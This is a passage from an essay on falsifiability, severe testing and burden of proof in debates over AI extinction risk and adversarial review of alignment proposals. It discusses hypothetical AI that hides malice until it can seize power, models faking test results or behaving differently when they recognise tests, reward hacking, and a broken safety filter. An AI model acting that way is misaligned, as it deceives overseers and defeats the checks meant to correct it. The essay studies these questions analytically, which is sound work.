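Critics can also seem to move the goalposts when each of them has been consistent. If another critic raises a new objection each time one is withdrawn, the developer faces an endless series of demands. A reader of Gyges's list complained of a different kind of shift, in which someone disputes that extinction is certain and is told that it is possible. Both claims may be worth defending, but a good argument against certainty may not be an argument against possibility.

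### What a finite search can settle

The philosopher Karl Popper set out the logic of falsifiability in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). A single white raven would prove the statement "There is a raven that is not black", but no search can refute it, because nobody can look everywhere at all times. A white raven would also refute "All ravens are black", which no number of black ravens can prove.

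Statements about alignment proposals behave in the same way.

| Statement | If reviewers find a clear failure | If a finite search finds none |
|---|---|---|
| "This proposal has a failure" | Proved | Still open |
| "This proposal has no failure" | Refuted | Still open |
| "Every proposal has a failure" | Still open, because other proposals remain | Still open |
| "This team will find a failure in this proposal within 500 hours" | Proved, if they find it in time | Refuted, once the 500 hours are over |

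The claim that every proposal has a failure is the hardest to settle. Reviewers could prove it by searching only if they broke every proposal anyone could ever make, and they couldn't refute it that way because no finite search can show that a proposal has no failure. Settling it would take a general proof, such as one that alignment is impossible or that some method works, and we could trust that proof only as far as we trust its assumptions.

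Popper thought that unfalsifiable statements lay outside empirical science, but not that they were meaningless or false. The statement "This lock has a weakness" may be true, and the lock's owner may have good reason to act on it, even though no locksmith could ever refute it. Showing that a pessimistic claim is unfalsifiable therefore establishes that observations can't count decisively against it, but doesn't establish that it is wrong.

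Popper's account also suits the critics fairly well as long as they only attack proposals. "This method has no failure" is the kind of bold hypothesis he wanted scientists to put forward and then try hard to refute, and the breaker is attempting that refutation. A breaker doesn't need a falsifiable theory to do this, just as a bank's penetration testers don't need a theory of banks. The charge of unfalsifiability starts to apply when a breaker moves from "I will try to break this" to "Nothing anyone proposes will work".

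Popper knew that scientists have to stop testing somewhere. They can always test an observation report further, for instance by checking the instrument and then the device used to check it. Logic sets no end to this, so scientists stop when they decide they are satisfied for now, and they may change their minds later. Popper compared science to a building on piles in a swamp, where the builders stop driving the piles when they are firm enough to carry the structure, even though they haven't reached rock. A stopping rule for an adversarial review is a decision of this kind. The comparison also suggests a limit, since a review that is enough to support a modest conclusion may not support a stronger one.

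### A prediction that can fail

Suppose a critic predicts before a review that the team will find a clear counterexample to a proposal within 500 hours, and judges have agreed to decide what counts as clear. If the team finds none in that time, everyone can see that the critic was wrong.

But the critic had relied on two beliefs, that the proposal had a flaw and that this team would find it in 500 hours. The prediction failed, so at least one of them was false, but we can't tell which. The critic can still believe the proposal is flawed and give up only the belief that this team would find the flaw in that time. That may look like an excuse, but it may also be correct, because teams do miss flaws.

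Seeded flaws make this retreat harder to defend. If the team found 18 of 20 planted flaws, the critic can no longer blame the team's general ability and has to claim that the real flaw is of a different kind from the planted ones. If the critic can describe that kind, somebody can plant examples of it for the next review. A critic who says only that nobody can conceive of that kind is making a claim no review can test, and should admit this before anyone pays for another review.

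A critic can also avoid embarrassment by predicting very little, so it helps to ask for probabilities. Suppose two critics both put the chance that a proposal has a flaw at 0.95. The bold critic thinks the team has a 0.9 chance of finding a flaw if there is one, so the chance of a find is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The cautious critic puts the team's chance at only 0.3, which lowers the chance of a find to about 0.29. A defender of the proposal puts the chance of a flaw at 0.2 and agrees with the bold critic about the team, so the defender expects a find with a probability of 0.18.

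Once the result is known, a reader can compare a critic with the defender by dividing the probability the critic gave that result by the probability the defender gave it. If the reader trusted them equally beforehand, this ratio should become the reader's odds in favor of the critic.

| Critic | If the team finds a flaw, odds shift to the critic by a factor of | If it finds none, odds shift to the defender by a factor of |
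|---|---|---|
| Bold | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Cautious | 1.6 | 1.1 |

A clean result would count heavily against the bold critic but hardly at all against the cautious critic, who would also gain little from a find. For reviews of five separate proposals, the bold critic would put the chance of five clean results at about one in 16,000, the cautious critic at 19% and the defender at 37%. Five clean reviews would discredit the bold critic, but they would favour the defender over the cautious critic by a factor of only two.

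The cautious critic's numbers imply that the team would miss 70% of flaws. Planting a few flaws and counting how many the team finds can test this. If the team does miss that many, the developer shouldn't rely on its clean results either.

### What would have happened if the claim were false

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues for a stricter standard than falsifiability. She holds that data support a claim only if it has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown it to be false if it were false. A horoscope that predicts "challenges and opportunities" gains no support when it seems to come true, because it would have seemed true whatever happened.

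By this standard, the same evidence can be strong for one claim and weak for another. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, in many situations that were not in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. That is a severe test of the claim that AI seldom plots this way in ordinary use, because people would probably have noticed if it did. It is a much weaker test of how AI would behave if it could seize power. S.K. notes that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now.

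The theory of hidden malice does no better by this standard. If a malicious AI would behave just as well today as a friendly one, today's good behaviour neither refutes nor supports the theory. Its proponents need other evidence, which is a large part of what Barnett and colleagues were asking for.

Predictions that everybody already accepts are weak tests too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay disputes that Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting how modern AI would misbehave. Reinforcement learning researchers, who train programs by rewarding them, had long known that a program may collect rewards without doing what its designers wanted. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot meant to follow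 a track earned its reward by driving back and forth along one straight stretch. Pessimists and optimists who have read these papers can both predict more behaviour like this and will probably be right, so a bet between them is informative only if it concerns something they disagree about.

Mayo's standard applies to rejections as well. A failure story is evidence against a proposal only if the reviewers probably wouldn't have produced one for a sound proposal. No alignment method is known to be sound, so the reviewers would have to be tested on something else. For example, an organiser could give them ten designs for small computer protocols, five with proofs of correctness and five with subtle flaws, without saying which are which. If they reject all five flawed designs and four of the five correct ones, a rejection by them raises the odds of a flaw by a factor of only 1.25. If they reject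 none of the correct ones, their objections deserve much more weight, at least on problems like these. The test wouldn't measure how well they judge failure stories about AI systems that don't yet exist, which are the ones people argue about most.

### From a clean review to a safe system

After a clean 500-hour review, the developer can say that a particular team found no failures in a particular version of the system. To conclude that the system will be safe in use, the developer must also assume that it will not encounter or develop a failure that the reviewers could not have found.

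A system might find such a failure by searching harder than the reviewers did. For example, an assistant that earns rewards when its code passes tests could find a way to fake the results that no reviewer had tried. A system might also develop such a failure if its developers retrain it or if it gains an ability it lacked during the review.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise for superintelligent AI. They argue that developers can test their ideas only before AI is able to kill everyone, but need them to work on the first try after that. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between these periods. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which it can resist control only in some circumstances and developers can watch for problems and correct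 them. They argue that OpenAI's models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and patched them.

S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, in which a company improves its models step by step and still loses control. Training makes a model called Agent-3 misaligned, and nobody notices because researchers can't read its reasoning. They find out only after its successor, Agent-4, has turned against them. The story shows that gradual progress might come without a warning, but not how likely that is. S.K. also mentions a detail that could be observed in real models. The forecasters say that misalignment would be much easier to notice, and their story more optimistic, if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English. A critic who relies on the story could therefore promise to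 worry less if, by some agreed stage, models' written reasoning still matched what they went on to do.

An organiser could also gather evidence on the premise by giving 20 systems that had passed a 500-hour review to a second team with better tools. If the second team broke only one of them, a moderate increase in the searchers' ability would seem to matter little. If it broke 12, nobody should rely on a pass to hold against a system that searches better than the first team. In one discouraging precedent, outside experts broke Anthropic's two-stage filter, although the participants in its bounty did not.

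Researchers could also check whether a model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test. S.K. thinks the leading models probably know when people are testing them. If a model behaved equally well whether or not it showed signs of suspicion, the premise would gain some support, though a model could also hide its suspicion.

All of this evidence comes from systems that people could study, and it becomes less relevant as the deployed system becomes more capable than those systems. A developer can make the premise easier to support by relying on it for less. In a limited trial like that of the coding assistant, the premise has to cover only a small step beyond the evidence. If the company wants to hand over control to a far more capable successor, nearly the whole argument depends on the premise, and a clean review of the older model adds little support.

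### Who has to prove what

Researchers who use the worst-case rule can reply that they meant it for choosing what to work on, not for certifying products or forecasting disasters. But then the rejections alone are not evidence about the world. Even if breakers defeated a hundred methods, many of those methods might still work in practice if the test cases were improbable, so a pessimist who cites the rejections has to show separately that the test cases are likely.

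They can also point out that the builder-breaker game can end, either with a method that survives or with a simple case that defeats every method. A critic of the rule may accept this and still object that a search without a deadline can go on for decades without reaching either ending. A research group could answer this objection by announcing how far it would lower its estimate of success if neither had happened after, say, three years.

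The hardest dispute is over the burden of proof. In the game the builder bears it, and many people who worry about AI think builders should bear it outside the game too. S.K. argues that anyone who rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion has to believe that extremely powerful AI is impossible, that people can align it by testing weaker systems, or that alignment carries over easily from one system to the next. A commenter on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay adds that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the behaviour they concern may not appear until AI is very capable. The commenter argues that if a person can already think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI might think of it too, and that it is silly to reply that there is no empirical evidence.

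Even a valid argument is only as convincing as its premises, and some of the premises here are disputed empirical claims about how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which produced creatures whose tastes would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could influence behaviour only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They therefore expect a much closer match between what developers train for and what they get. The same forum commenter replies that developers adjust all those parameters through one simple scoring formula and one simple update rule, both short enough to fit in a genome, so they have less control than it seems. Researchers can partly settle this by having each side predict, from the training data alone,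 how a new model will behave in situations the data don't cover, and having a third party score the predictions.

Barnett and colleagues call total catastrophe an extreme thesis that needs far stronger evidence than the book provides. Gyges regards AI as a roughly normal science, perhaps more dangerous than physics or biology but not different in kind, and considers a complete ban unjustified and probably counterproductive.

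We can't choose between these defaults by logic alone, but considering the stakes can help. S.K. supposes that a superintelligent AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, and concludes that nobody should build it until the risk of extinction is negligible. In a simple expected-value calculation, building it would be wrong if the loss were more than four times the gain, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Most people would probably think extinction is at least that bad, especially if waiting a few decades would only delay the utopia. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the loss would have to be about a million times the gain. The argument therefore needs an estimate of the probability, but S.K.'s 20% is only a supposition, and a claim that no observation can affect is a poor source for such an estimate.

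It seems fairest to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act on a claim at other people's risk. A company that wants to release a powerful system should have to support the claim that the system is safe enough. Someone who wants governments to ban AI research for decades should have to support the claim that it is dangerous enough, since a ban would require everyone else to give up the benefits, which could include medical treatments. Neither side can meet its burden by showing that the other has failed. If both fail, people still have to choose, and they have reason to prefer steps they can reverse.

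The optimists' claims must be testable as well. "Developers will make AI safe through trial and error" has no deadline, and whenever a model misbehaves, defenders of the claim can say that the next version will fix the problem. Like the critic's promise of another flaw, that reply can't be refuted unless whoever makes it commits to a prediction in advance. For example, a developer could predict that its next release will cheat on fewer than 1% of an agreed set of coding tasks, and say what it will conclude if the release cheats on 5%. Barnett and colleagues can fairly point to the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as a track record. That is good evidence about similar models, but the dispute is about models of a different kind.

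### Where a limit on effort helps

A limit on effort does not make the claim "No proposal works" falsifiable. Critics can replace that claim with predictions about particular teams, proposals and dates. If bold predictions keep failing, other people will have good reason to stop listening to the critics. Someone could still believe the general claim after that without contradicting any observation. But because they refused to count the failure of adversarial reviews as evidence against the claim, they can no longer cite the success of such reviews as evidence for it.

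A time limit is almost useless for a method that could reject anything. A breaker who can tell a plausible failure story about any proposal can do it in 500 hours, and probably in five. The standard for a counterexample is what constrains such a breaker, such as Christiano's demand for details when Rohin Shah offered him a story that seemed to fit every method. Practice on designs with known answers would help show whether a breaker's standard separates good proposals from bad ones. Without some such check, a shorter review only produces the same rejections in less time.

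The remedy works best against shifting standards. When a critic has signed a definition of a break and accepted the judges, anyone can compare a later objection with those terms. The developer has to sign too. People who didn't sign remain free to object, and signatories should also be free to, since an honest critic may learn something new after a review ends. For example, someone who agreed in early July 2022 that SIKE had withstood enough attacks would have been right to withdraw that agreement at the end of the month. The terms can require a returning critic to point to one of the agreed triggers for reopening the review. Further reflection would then be enough only if it had identified a failure.
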